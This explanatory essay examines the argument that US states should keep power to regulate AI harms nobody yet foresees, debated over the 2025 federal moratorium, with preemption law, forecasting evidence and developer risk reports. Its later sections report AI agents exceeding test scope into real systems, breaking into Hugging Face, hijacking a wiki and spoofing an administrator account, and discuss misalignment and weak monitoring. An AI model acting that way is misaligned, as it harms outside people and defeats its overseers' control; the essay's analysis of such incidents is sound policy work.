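# The argument that US states are a necessary check on AI harms not yet understood

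## The argument and the dispute it comes from

The argument is that the fifty US states should stay free to make and enforce their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws, because nobody knows what AI will be able to do in ten years and Congress may not act when new harms appear. State officials, members of Congress and the head of one leading AI company made this argument in May and June 2025 against a proposal in Congress, known as the moratorium, to bar states from enforcing AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out the proposal on 1 July 2025, but the argument is still in use. In June 2026 state legislators wrote to Congress to oppose a newer draft bill at what they called "a moment of uncertainty and new risks", according to StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*.

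### States, Congress and preemption

US states can legislate without permission from Congress. Each has a general authority, traditionally called the police power, to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. Most law on fraud, personal injury and crime is state law. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, including the power to regulate commerce among the states, which covers nearly every product on the national market. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

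Lawyers call this displacement of state law "preemption." *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), an R Street Institute guide sympathetic to the proposal, describes three ways it can happen. A state law may give way because it conflicts with a federal one, or because Congress meant to regulate a whole field by itself. Congress may also explicitly forbid certain state laws, which is called express preemption, as the moratorium would have done. Under the presumption against preemption, courts do not read a federal statute as overriding the historic police powers of the states unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose" of Congress, though lawyers disagree about whether the presumption applies when a statute contains an express ban.

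Generally applicable law covers everyone and does not single out AI. It includes consumer protection statutes, the law of negligence (the duty to take reasonable care not to injure others) and the law of nuisance. A company that deceives its customers through a chatbot breaks the same consumer statute as one that deceives them by mail. The attorney general of Massachusetts made this point to businesses in a 2024 advisory letter, which Frazier and Thierer cite. If such law can deal with whatever harms AI causes next, a ban on AI-specific state laws would remove little protection.

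By the spring of 2025, Congress had passed no general AI law, but the states had many AI-specific laws to lose. Tuquero (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that state lawmakers filed more than 1,000 AI bills in the first months of that year, and that 28 states and the Virgin Islands adopted at least 75 measures.

### What the moratorium would have barred

The moratorium was a short clause in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a very long budget bill that the House of Representatives passed by 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. The bill used budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass fiscal legislation by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Many members seem not to have noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican representative from Georgia, learned of it only after voting for the bill.

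The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the clause, reproduces the full House text in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025). For ten years after enactment, no state, city or county could enforce any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The text defined automated decision systems broadly, as any computation derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences or replaces a human decision. An old-fashioned statistical credit score would seem to qualify.

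The ban was on enforcement. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, pointed out that states could still have passed AI laws, though she thought it unlikely that they would pass laws they could not enforce. Maria Cantwell was the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and her list of laws at risk gives a fair idea of what states were doing at the time:

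- Colorado's duty on developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination;
- Utah's rule that certain businesses must tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI;
- Tennessee's protection of a performer's voice against imitation;
- Montana's right for a candidate to sue over an election deepfake, a realistic fake image or recording made with AI;
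- Maryland's conditions on the AI that its own agencies buy.

The ban had two exemptions. One, which is harder to read than it looks, covered laws that met three conditions. First, the law's primary purpose and effect had to be to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline official procedures to help its adoption. Second, the law could place no substantive requirement on AI, such as one on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability or tax, unless federal law imposed that requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it equally on comparable systems without AI. Third, any fee or bond had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for comparable systems.

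The drafters joined these conditions with "and". If that word is taken literally, an ordinary consumer protection statute fails the first condition, since no legislature passed it to help AI spread. Frazier and Thierer treat the conditions as separate exceptions and conclude that general law would have continued to apply to AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the same assurance. A court could have reached the same result by holding that a statute that covers everyone does not "regulate" AI, and the presumption against preemption would have supported that holding. But a state would have had to win that case before it could rely on the result.

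The other exemption was for any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, records this as a late change made before the House vote. On Cantwell's reading, a state could have prosecuted someone for spreading a sexual deepfake but could not have enforced a deepfake law that let the victim sue. The exemption matters more for harms not yet known than opponents acknowledged, because a legislature facing a new danger in 2030 could have made the conduct a crime. But criminal law punishes defined acts after they happen, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and is poorly suited to making a company test a product or report what went wrong.

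The proposal changed in the Senate, where the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of reconciliation bills. On 5 June the Commerce Committee, led by the Texas Republican Ted Cruz, replaced the flat ban with a condition under which states that declined to suspend their AI laws would lose grants from a $42 billion federal broadband programme. By the time of the vote, the condition applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated with Cruz over a version that would have lasted five years. When the talks failed, she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the provision, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). President Trump signed the bill,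 without the moratorium, on 4 July.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, but senators had different reasons, so the vote does not measure support for the argument from ignorance. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Even Cruz, its chief backer in the Senate, voted to remove it. Other Republicans had liked its aim but objected to the bill used to pass it. Blackburn's stated reason was that protections were already missing. Until Congress passed laws on children's online safety and on privacy, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". The quotation comes from *Senate strikes potential AI moratorium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the pseudonymous T_W, who suspected that a five-year version could have passed narrowly.

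### The argument in its makers' words

In May, forty state attorneys general wrote to Congress that imposing a broad moratorium "while Congress fails to act in this area" was irresponsible, in a passage quoted in KSL's *AI regulation ban meets opposition from state attorneys general*. They rested most of their case on harms that consumers already faced and on state laws already in force. People sometimes cite the letter for the argument from unforeseen harm, but only one sentence in it concerns further matters "unforeseeable today." That emphasis makes sense for officials whose work is enforcement, and most of their letter would stand even if AI caused no unforeseen harm.

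Greene's first objection was that nobody knew what AI would become. On 3 June she wrote on X that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" within ten years, and that giving it free rein while tying the states' hands was "potentially dangerous". In a part of the post quoted by the Washington Examiner, she added that even the experts warn that they do not know what it may become capable of. The next day she told Caldwell (2025), in an interview for *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, that nobody, including AI's creators, knew what it would be in one year, five years or ten. She also objected that the clause violated states' rights. This constitutional objection does not depend on AI, and she would presumably have raised it against a ten-year ban on state laws about any other subject.

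Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opposed the moratorium because AI was advancing so quickly. He made his case in the New York Times in early June, and The Hill quoted it at length in *Anthropic CEO*. Amodei called the reasons for the moratorium understandable but the moratorium itself "far too blunt an instrument". He thought AI could transform the world in as little as two years, and wrote that over ten, "all bets are off". Without a federal plan, the moratorium would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop". Two weeks earlier, at a company conference, he had compared it to ripping out a car's steering wheel with no way to put it back for ten years, as opposed to merely deciding not to steer yet. The insurance trade site Carrier Management carried Bloomberg's report of the remark.

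On the same day as Greene's post, 260 state legislators from all fifty states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and an independent) sent Congress a letter. The Transparency Coalition, which helped to organise it, reproduces the main passages in *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress*. The legislators wrote that the moratorium would "restrict policymakers from responding to emerging issues" in a decade when AI would raise some of the most important policy questions. They too spent much of the letter on present harms, such as scams aimed at the elderly, but they went beyond Greene and Amodei by giving reasons to look to the states. They argued that state and local governments were nimbler than Congress, and pointed to "the long absence of federal action to address privacy and social media harms".

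Pete Furlong, a policy researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, made the argument in its simplest form. He told Tuquero that the moratorium's length would stop states from addressing "emergent harms that we're not even aware of yet". The National Conference of State Legislatures, or NCSL (2025), which serves legislators and their staff in every state, argued in May that "legislative flexibility is essential" because the implications of AI were continually evolving.

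Nearly all of these statements depend heavily on the length of the ban. Greene, Amodei and Furlong each spoke of ten years. A twelve-month pause would have exposed the states to far fewer developments that nobody could foresee, and someone who accepts everything Amodei wrote could consistently have voted for one. His forecast of fundamental change within two years means that a tolerable pause must be short, but it does not rule one out.

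### The premises

None of these people set the argument out step by step. It needs four premises:

1. Serious AI harms may appear within the decade that nobody can now describe.
2. Congress may not respond to them in time.
3. States can respond usefully.
4. Leaving the states free costs less than the harm that their responses would avoid.

Greene supplied the first claim and relied on it most. It is modest because it is only about what may happen, and the moratorium's strongest supporters did not deny it. But it doesn't by itself justify a role for the states, since a federal agency with broad powers would address the concern at least as well as fifty legislatures.

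The second premise brings in the states, and the opponents supported it with Congress's past failures to act. State legislators observed in an undated open letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, that the last major federal law on data privacy was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998. Johnson told reporters that a federal response was appropriate and implied that one would come. Greene answered that she had not read that bill yet and would not "destroy federalism" on a promise. The premise is about probabilities and the record supports it, but Congress's inaction on social media is only a rough guide to how it would behave in an AI emergency.

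In their statements of May and June, the legislators mostly asserted the third premise. They called the states laboratories of democracy, which try out policies that Congress can later copy, and pointed to laws the states had already passed. Those laws deal with harms that somebody had already described. The first premise makes the third harder to defend, because someone who cannot say what a harm will be cannot promise that a single state will be able to reach it. A danger might arise inside a laboratory on the other side of the country, or spread everywhere within hours.

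The fourth premise is the one the opponents discussed least and their adversaries discussed most. Industry complained that a patchwork of differing state laws would be costly to comply with and would benefit China. Greene offered a partial reply, telling Caldwell that governors want jobs, so many states would pass very few AI laws and the burden would stay small. Brandon Guffey, the South Carolina Republican who led the legislators' letter, said that stifling innovation was the last thing he wanted. Neither of them weighed the cost of compliance against the harm that state laws would avoid, and it isn't obvious how they could have. An economist can at least estimate the cost, but by the first premise, nobody can describe the harm.

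Supporters of the moratorium could use the same ignorance as an argument for it. If nobody knows what the harms will be, nobody knows how to write special rules against them, and fifty legislatures guessing separately will do damage, while general law can already deal with the harms that do occur. Frazier and Thierer take roughly this position. They credit the growth of the internet to Congress's decision in the 1990s not to solve "every hypothetical concern" in advance, and they note that Congress limited state power in those years without putting new federal regulation in its place. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 overrode state rules that kept companies out of the telephone business, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access. These precedents are real but narrow, since one dealt with barriers to entry and the other with taxes, and neither suspended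 every law a state might pass about a technology.

Johnson also argued that overregulation by some states could leave the country exposed to its enemies. He told The Daily Signal that some of the analysis behind this was classified, so outsiders cannot judge it.

### Two conclusions

People draw two conclusions from the same premises, one much stronger than the other. The weaker, keeping state power, is that states should stay free to act when new harms appear. The stronger, legislating now, is that states should pass AI laws before anyone understands the harms. The weaker conclusion doesn't imply the stronger, because a state can keep its power and leave it unused for years.

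Greene drew only the first conclusion. She was content for many states to do little, as long as the choice remained theirs. Most of the others also drew it, but they wanted states to keep their power only until Congress offered something worth having in exchange. Blackburn took this position in her statement, as did Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, another group behind the legislators' letter. MacKenzie reports in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that Carson saw "room for a debate" about preempting a targeted set of state laws once a federal framework existed.

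Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, signed the letter of the forty. In a later letter of his own, *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress RE*, he wrote that the best federal framework would preempt the states in most areas and leave their attorneys general to enforce the federal standards. He conceded that state action risked "unnecessary and burdensome costs" and gave Colorado's AI law as the example. He was arguing for state power as a second-best, which suggests that not everyone who signed the letter of the forty was defending state AI law on principle.

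Amodei also supports state laws as a backstop. In June 2025 he wanted a federal transparency standard that would require AI companies to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and reducing the risks. In the meantime, states could pass narrow laws of the same type, which the national standard could then supersede. He has an interest in the outcome, since he runs a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) and such a standard would bind his rivals as well. But commercial interest alone does not explain his position, because OpenAI, in much the same commercial position, had asked the White House in March for protection against state laws on the safety of advanced models.

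A year later Amodei explained the reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic saw that dangerous capabilities might arrive but did not know what form they would take, so early laws were likely to impose pointless duties "while missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". The company had already seen this problem in its own voluntary safety rules. Anthropic therefore backed measures that would "preserve optionality" or improve understanding of what was coming, including transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. By June 2026 he judged that the risks had become clear, and he called for binding rules, with mandatory third-party tests and a government power to block a model's release.

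Amodei therefore treated not knowing the harms as a reason to oppose detailed legislation and to favour light legislation that produces information. This is the most careful use of the argument in the dispute. The four premises support keeping state power fairly directly, but they support legislating now only if one adds that some laws are worth having whatever the harm turns out to be. The likeliest candidates are laws requiring disclosure of test results or reporting of accidents.

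State legislators were the most inclined to legislate now. In the undated open letter, they reasoned that Congress would probably not act, so they began drafting state laws on transparency, consumer privacy and automated decisions, which are familiar problems. The June 2025 letter likewise defended existing statutes, which did not require the premise about unknown harms.

### The reasons states have given

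If fear of the unknown drove state policy, it should show in the documents where states explain their interest in AI. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) counted 31 states that had set up committees or task forces to study AI, 18 of which had published reports. They read all 18 and coded the aims each committee stated, the benefits and risks it discussed and the remedies it proposed. Because these are reports rather than bills, they show how officials were thinking but not why any particular law passed.

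Three motives were most common, and a committee could have more than one. Fifteen of the 18 committees wanted responsible governance of AI, 11 wanted economic growth, and 10 wanted to improve how government works. The coding scheme also had categories for a lack of federal oversight and for worry about unintended consequences, the two motives closest to the 2025 argument, but Migineishvili and colleagues gave no figures for how common either was.

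Their figures also show that the committees gave benefits more room than risks in many sectors, and that the risks they did name were mostly familiar ones. Of the reports, 61% mentioned unfair discrimination and 44% mentioned loss of privacy. Only 16% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research literature. None mentioned AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, which 48% of that literature mentioned. Both sets of percentages count any mention, however brief, and the research literature used here was written to catalogue AI risks, so the comparison may make the committees look more complacent than they were. Even so, researchers had already described many of the dangers that the reports left out. The figures don't show what states might do about harms that nobody has thought of.

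Several committees did not recommend new laws. Vermont's task force, which reported in 2020, advised against new state regulations specific to AI "at this time", and Georgia's asked the legislature to keep monitoring. Both positions left the states free to legislate later. New Jersey's task force did reason from how little was understood about generative AI, but it reached a different conclusion from Greene's. Its members wrote that some people might think it best to wait until the technology was better understood, but they thought the state government should speed up its own use of AI without waiting.

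## How far the harms of AI can be foreseen

Greene said that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years, but the first premise is about harms that nobody can now describe. People may know what a technology can do and still not foresee its harms. Manufacturers had put the same gases in spray cans for decades before two chemists suggested, in 1974, that those gases might destroy the ozone layer. People can also foresee a harm before the technology is ready, as when researchers described voice-cloning fraud before the software was good enough to make it common.

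### Three kinds of ignorance

The harms of AI may be unknown in three senses. First, a harm may have been described without anyone knowing how likely it is. Biologists have long described how a novice might make a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help, but they disagree about the probability. Second, a capability may be known but not its effects. Engineers can measure how much of an AI researcher's work a model can do, but they cannot say what will happen to the economy, or to the pace of AI development, once models do most of it. Third, there may be harms that nobody has thought of yet, so no current example can be given.

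Taken literally, the first premise is about harms no one has imagined, and Furlong plainly meant it that way. But the argument for keeping state power doesn't depend on such harms. A state also has reason to stay free to act when a harm has been described but its probability is unknown, in case it becomes more likely, or when a capability is known but its effects have yet to appear.

The argument about unimagined harms matters most when Congress considers a compromise, such as a moratorium on state AI laws with exceptions for laws that address known harms. The five-year version that Blackburn and Cruz discussed had exceptions, including one for laws on children's online safety. But no list of exceptions can include a harm that nobody has thought of. The right exceptions could satisfy someone who fears only deepfakes and chatbot scams, but someone who fears unimagined harms could not accept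 a long moratorium.

The rest of the argument is stronger for harms that have been described, because a state can prepare for them and an economist can at least guess at their cost. Detailed laws also depend on a description of the harm, while disclosure duties of the sort Amodei favoured suit a known capability with unknown effects.

Supporters of the moratorium argue that nobody can write sensible rules against harms nobody understands. This is a strong objection to laws aimed at harms nobody has imagined, but a much weaker one where legislators can already describe the harm and are unsure only how likely it is.

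### What forecasters missed

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants, some of them specialists and the others superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Outcomes are now known for 38 of the 172 questions. Both groups underestimated AI. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened.

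| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 8.6% sometimes happens, so the Olympiad alone would not show that the specialists reasoned badly. But all four errors are in the same direction. One general advance in language models lies behind them all, so they are not independent, and the table is good evidence that people misjudged one very important trend.

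The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. The specialists' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So forecasters do not always underestimate new technology, and the AI results do not justify assuming that every development will come sooner than forecast. Individual forecasters also did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute says this is partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events, which did not occur.

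AI scores have since risen faster on a much harder test. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. The best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models. The rise took fourteen months, and the moratorium would have lasted more than eight times as long.

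Forecasters do better when they can follow a steady trend. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete, in hours a human expert would need. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty about the human times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and one plausible systematic error would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. An official relying on this measure would know roughly how fast AI was improving but much less about what it could do at a given time.

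Even the trend in AI capabilities can move faster than a short-term forecast predicts. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts expected the best time horizon at the end of the year, at an 80% success rate, to be 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* notes that the survey was still open at the time.

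### Why surprise about capability is not yet surprise about harm

An AI capability, such as gold-medal performance in mathematics, does no harm by itself. Before it does damage, someone has to release the model or let it run, a person or the model itself has to use the capability badly, and the usual defences have to fail. Each of these steps can take years or never happen. Test scores give almost no information about them, so Greene's observation about capabilities supports the first premise only indirectly. The 2022 tournament offers some evidence against a close connection between capability and harm, since AI progress exceeded the forecasts by a wide margin in the same years that many of the unlikely events on the list did not occur.

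When AI gains a capability sooner than experts expected, legislatures have less time to prepare for the harms it could cause. In a survey reported by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), specialists in biological risk expected that AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work only after 2030, but a model had already done so in early 2025. The specialists had still described the danger precisely and estimated its size. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% once AI had that skill. Their error about the date is serious for a legislature, since a harm it had meant to deal with in the 2030s may need attention now, but the harm itself was already known.

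The effects of an AI capability are harder to study than the capability itself, because people who agree about what AI can do still disagree about what would follow. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to predict what would happen if tests showed that AI had reached various levels of skill at AI research. Some people in the field expect that AI able to automate this research would transform the economy, while others doubt that the effect would be nearly that large. Eighteen people are too few to show how common either view is. The disagreement still matters, because it would be resolved only once such systems were in use and their effects had begun, and not by a better test of the model.

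### How well evaluators can measure the risk

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that many governments support, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and more than 100 other experts describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI becomes more capable quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective rule, but one that waits for firm evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma applies to harms that have already been described as well as to unimagined ones, so the case for uncertainty does not depend on exotic possibilities. It would be less severe if evidence were easy to gather, but even evaluators working with a company's private documents have struggled to get it.

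Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the most detailed recent attempt by a frontier developer to assess how dangerous its own models are. It rates the risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models.

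Two of the risk report's numbered claims concern the limits of foresight. The first is that a model is very unlikely to have severe misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. The company supports this with experience of earlier models, experiments in which staff deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The second is that "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong. A harm it had not imagined would make that claim false, and no test of a model can establish it. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

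METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would have detected the risk if it had been higher. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

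Their review was fairly light. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and they changed no conclusion. Even so, their findings make the word "low" less reassuring. If the models are safe chiefly because they cannot yet do enough damage, that reassurance weakens as they improve, and forecasters have underestimated capability more than anything else.

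METR had much fuller access for a second review, which covered the risk that AI speeds up AI research until people lose control of the AI. Anthropic set its early warning threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI began to help. The company judged, with less confidence than before, that its models had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. The two organisations had much of the same evidence and still could not settle whether the models had crossed it.

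Outsiders can judge even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied that review, omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it to keep information from competitors, which is a reasonable aim. Much of this evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it would not have ended the disagreement. But state legislators who want to know how close a danger is have to rely on a judgement without seeing most of the evidence for it.

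AI harms are hard to foresee partly because models can become too capable for existing tests to measure. In June METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without harder tasks. It still concluded from background evidence that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had also become too easy.

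Evaluators therefore rely on what happens after release. In March METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's view of the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. In May METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since. This reasoning is sensible for models already in use, but it cannot give advance warning of harms from the next model.

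### Harms that somebody had already named

The best evidence against the first premise is that AI has mostly done harm in ways people had predicted. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned of personalised machine-written phishing messages, impersonation using synthetic speech, faked videos of politicians and automated hacking. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, now includes many deepfakes and impersonation scams. Researchers had also discussed the main harms addressed by the laws on Cantwell's list before the states passed those laws.

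The stranger incidents of 2026 also fit a broad danger described ten years earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with Amodei as first author, described systems that damage their surroundings while pursuing an assigned task and systems that cheat on the measure of their success. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. An evaluation partner had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face,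 a platform for sharing models, is a third example of this danger.

Whether anyone had foreseen these events depends on how specifically they are described. Researchers had discussed AI agents that collude and escape their test environment. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, reports that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki as a message board for working on their tasks, and made an account whose name looked identical to the administrator's by replacing one Latin letter with its Cyrillic lookalike. Nobody had predicted those details, but a law doesn't need to predict them if it describes the conduct broadly enough. For a legislature, a harm is unimagined only if it falls outside every category in which a legislator could usefully write a duty, and far fewer harms do than the phrase "nobody knows" implies.

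Incident records are also biased toward familiar harms. People report the harms they recognise and file them under existing headings, so a new kind of harm is likely to go unreported or be mistaken for an old one. A slow harm with many causes, such as a gradual loss of skill among people who rely on AI, may never produce a reportable incident.

Even harms that people already know about can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' sessions and found three break-ins. In August it discovered that the search had missed some records, including one of a fourth break-in in January. It then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe. The company's blog post on its risk report describes a longer lapse, an eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. If a company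 with complete logs can take seven months to find a type of event it is looking for, the absence from public databases of harms no one has imagined is weak evidence that none has begun.

Legislators often know less than specialists, as the gaps in the state committees' reports suggest. An unknown harm in Greene's sense may therefore be one that researchers described long ago but her colleagues have not read about. This weakens the first premise as a claim about human knowledge, but not much as a claim about what legislatures will be ready for. The argument could be rewritten to rely only on legislators' ignorance.

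### What "within a decade" requires

Long-range forecasts are a further reason for doubt. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel considered AI that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. If the worst harms require AI this capable, the moratorium would probably expire long before they occurred.

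In a company survey reported in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 91% of Anthropic staff who answered expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff see the technology up close, but they often chose to work on it because they expected it to advance quickly, and the company benefits when others expect the same.

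The two surveys conflict less than their dates suggest. Making a single great discovery is much easier than beating strong professionals in every desk job at a reasonable price, so a person could expect the first in 2029 and the second in 2050 without contradiction. The panel also answered before AI saturated FrontierMath's hardest tier. Neither survey can show whose judgement deserves more trust over decades. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views of long-term risk, so a good record of predicting next year's benchmarks is little evidence that someone is right about 2050.

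The staff and the public disagreed mainly about how capable AI would become, and were closer on its effects. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about as strong in one group as in the other. Both groups were guessing and may both be wrong, but their agreement suggests that ordinary people can already picture at least the harm to jobs.

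The premise says only that serious harms *may* appear within the decade, so it can hold even if the median forecast is later, as long as the chance of earlier harm is too large to ignore. The experts who gave 2050 as their median also put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, again assuming that such AI arrives this century. Multiplying that by the 80% chance they gave of its arriving this century yields about one in five by 2039. This calculation is crude because it combines medians that may come from different people. The chance by 2035, when the moratorium would have ended, would be lower but still hard to call negligible.

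Serious harm may not require such powerful AI. The panel's experts gave a 24% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with agriculture in importance, and an 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. These figures measure importance, not damage, and 57.5% of the same experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over twenty years to be positive. But a change of that size can be good on balance and still do great harm to some people, and state law on injury and fraud exists to deal with that sort of harm.

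Almost any new technology has some chance of causing an unforeseen harm within ten years, so if that chance alone were enough to justify keeping state law, Congress could never displace state law on anything new. Opponents of preemption need a reason to think the chance is higher for AI. The forecasting record gives them one, because AI has repeatedly exceeded what specialists thought likely, and a technology that does this will reach new uses before anyone has studied them. Nobody has measured how much higher the chance is. A panel can estimate the probability of a harm that has been described to it, but not of one that nobody has thought of. The only guide to those harms is the history of other technologies, several of which did damage that their makers had not imagined.

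## What it is worth to keep the power to act

Even without knowing how likely an unforeseen harm is, one can ask what the country would lose if the states could not respond to it. The best argument for keeping state power is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, because a person can accept it while thinking the harm will probably never come.

### Why an open choice has value

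The idea comes from decisions about wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, asked whether a planner should develop land when development is permanent and the land's future value is uncertain. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the result with a two-period model. The planner can build now or leave the land alone. At the start of the second period, the planner learns what the land is worth wild and what it is worth developed.

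Suppose that in the second period developed land will be worth 50, while wild land will be worth either 80 or nothing, with equal probability. Wild land is worth 40 on average, so a planner who looks only at averages expects to build and values the second period at 50. A planner who waits to learn the value of wild land will keep it wild if it is worth 80 and build if it is worth nothing. That plan is worth 65, the average of 80 and 50. The extra 15 is the option value, which a planner who builds now gives up.

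Let W be the later value of the land if wild, D its later value if developed, and E a probability-weighted average. Waiting is worth E[max(W, D)], but a planner who ignores future news counts only max(E[W], E[D]). The first is never smaller than the second, even for a planner who does not mind risk, so the argument does not depend on a special fear of disaster.

Despite the option value, the planner should build if building now would earn 20 more in the first period than waiting, because that gain exceeds the loss of 15. The option value disappears if no news will arrive, or if the planner can undo the building at no cost. As Fisher points out, waiting is useful only to someone who will learn something and can still change course.

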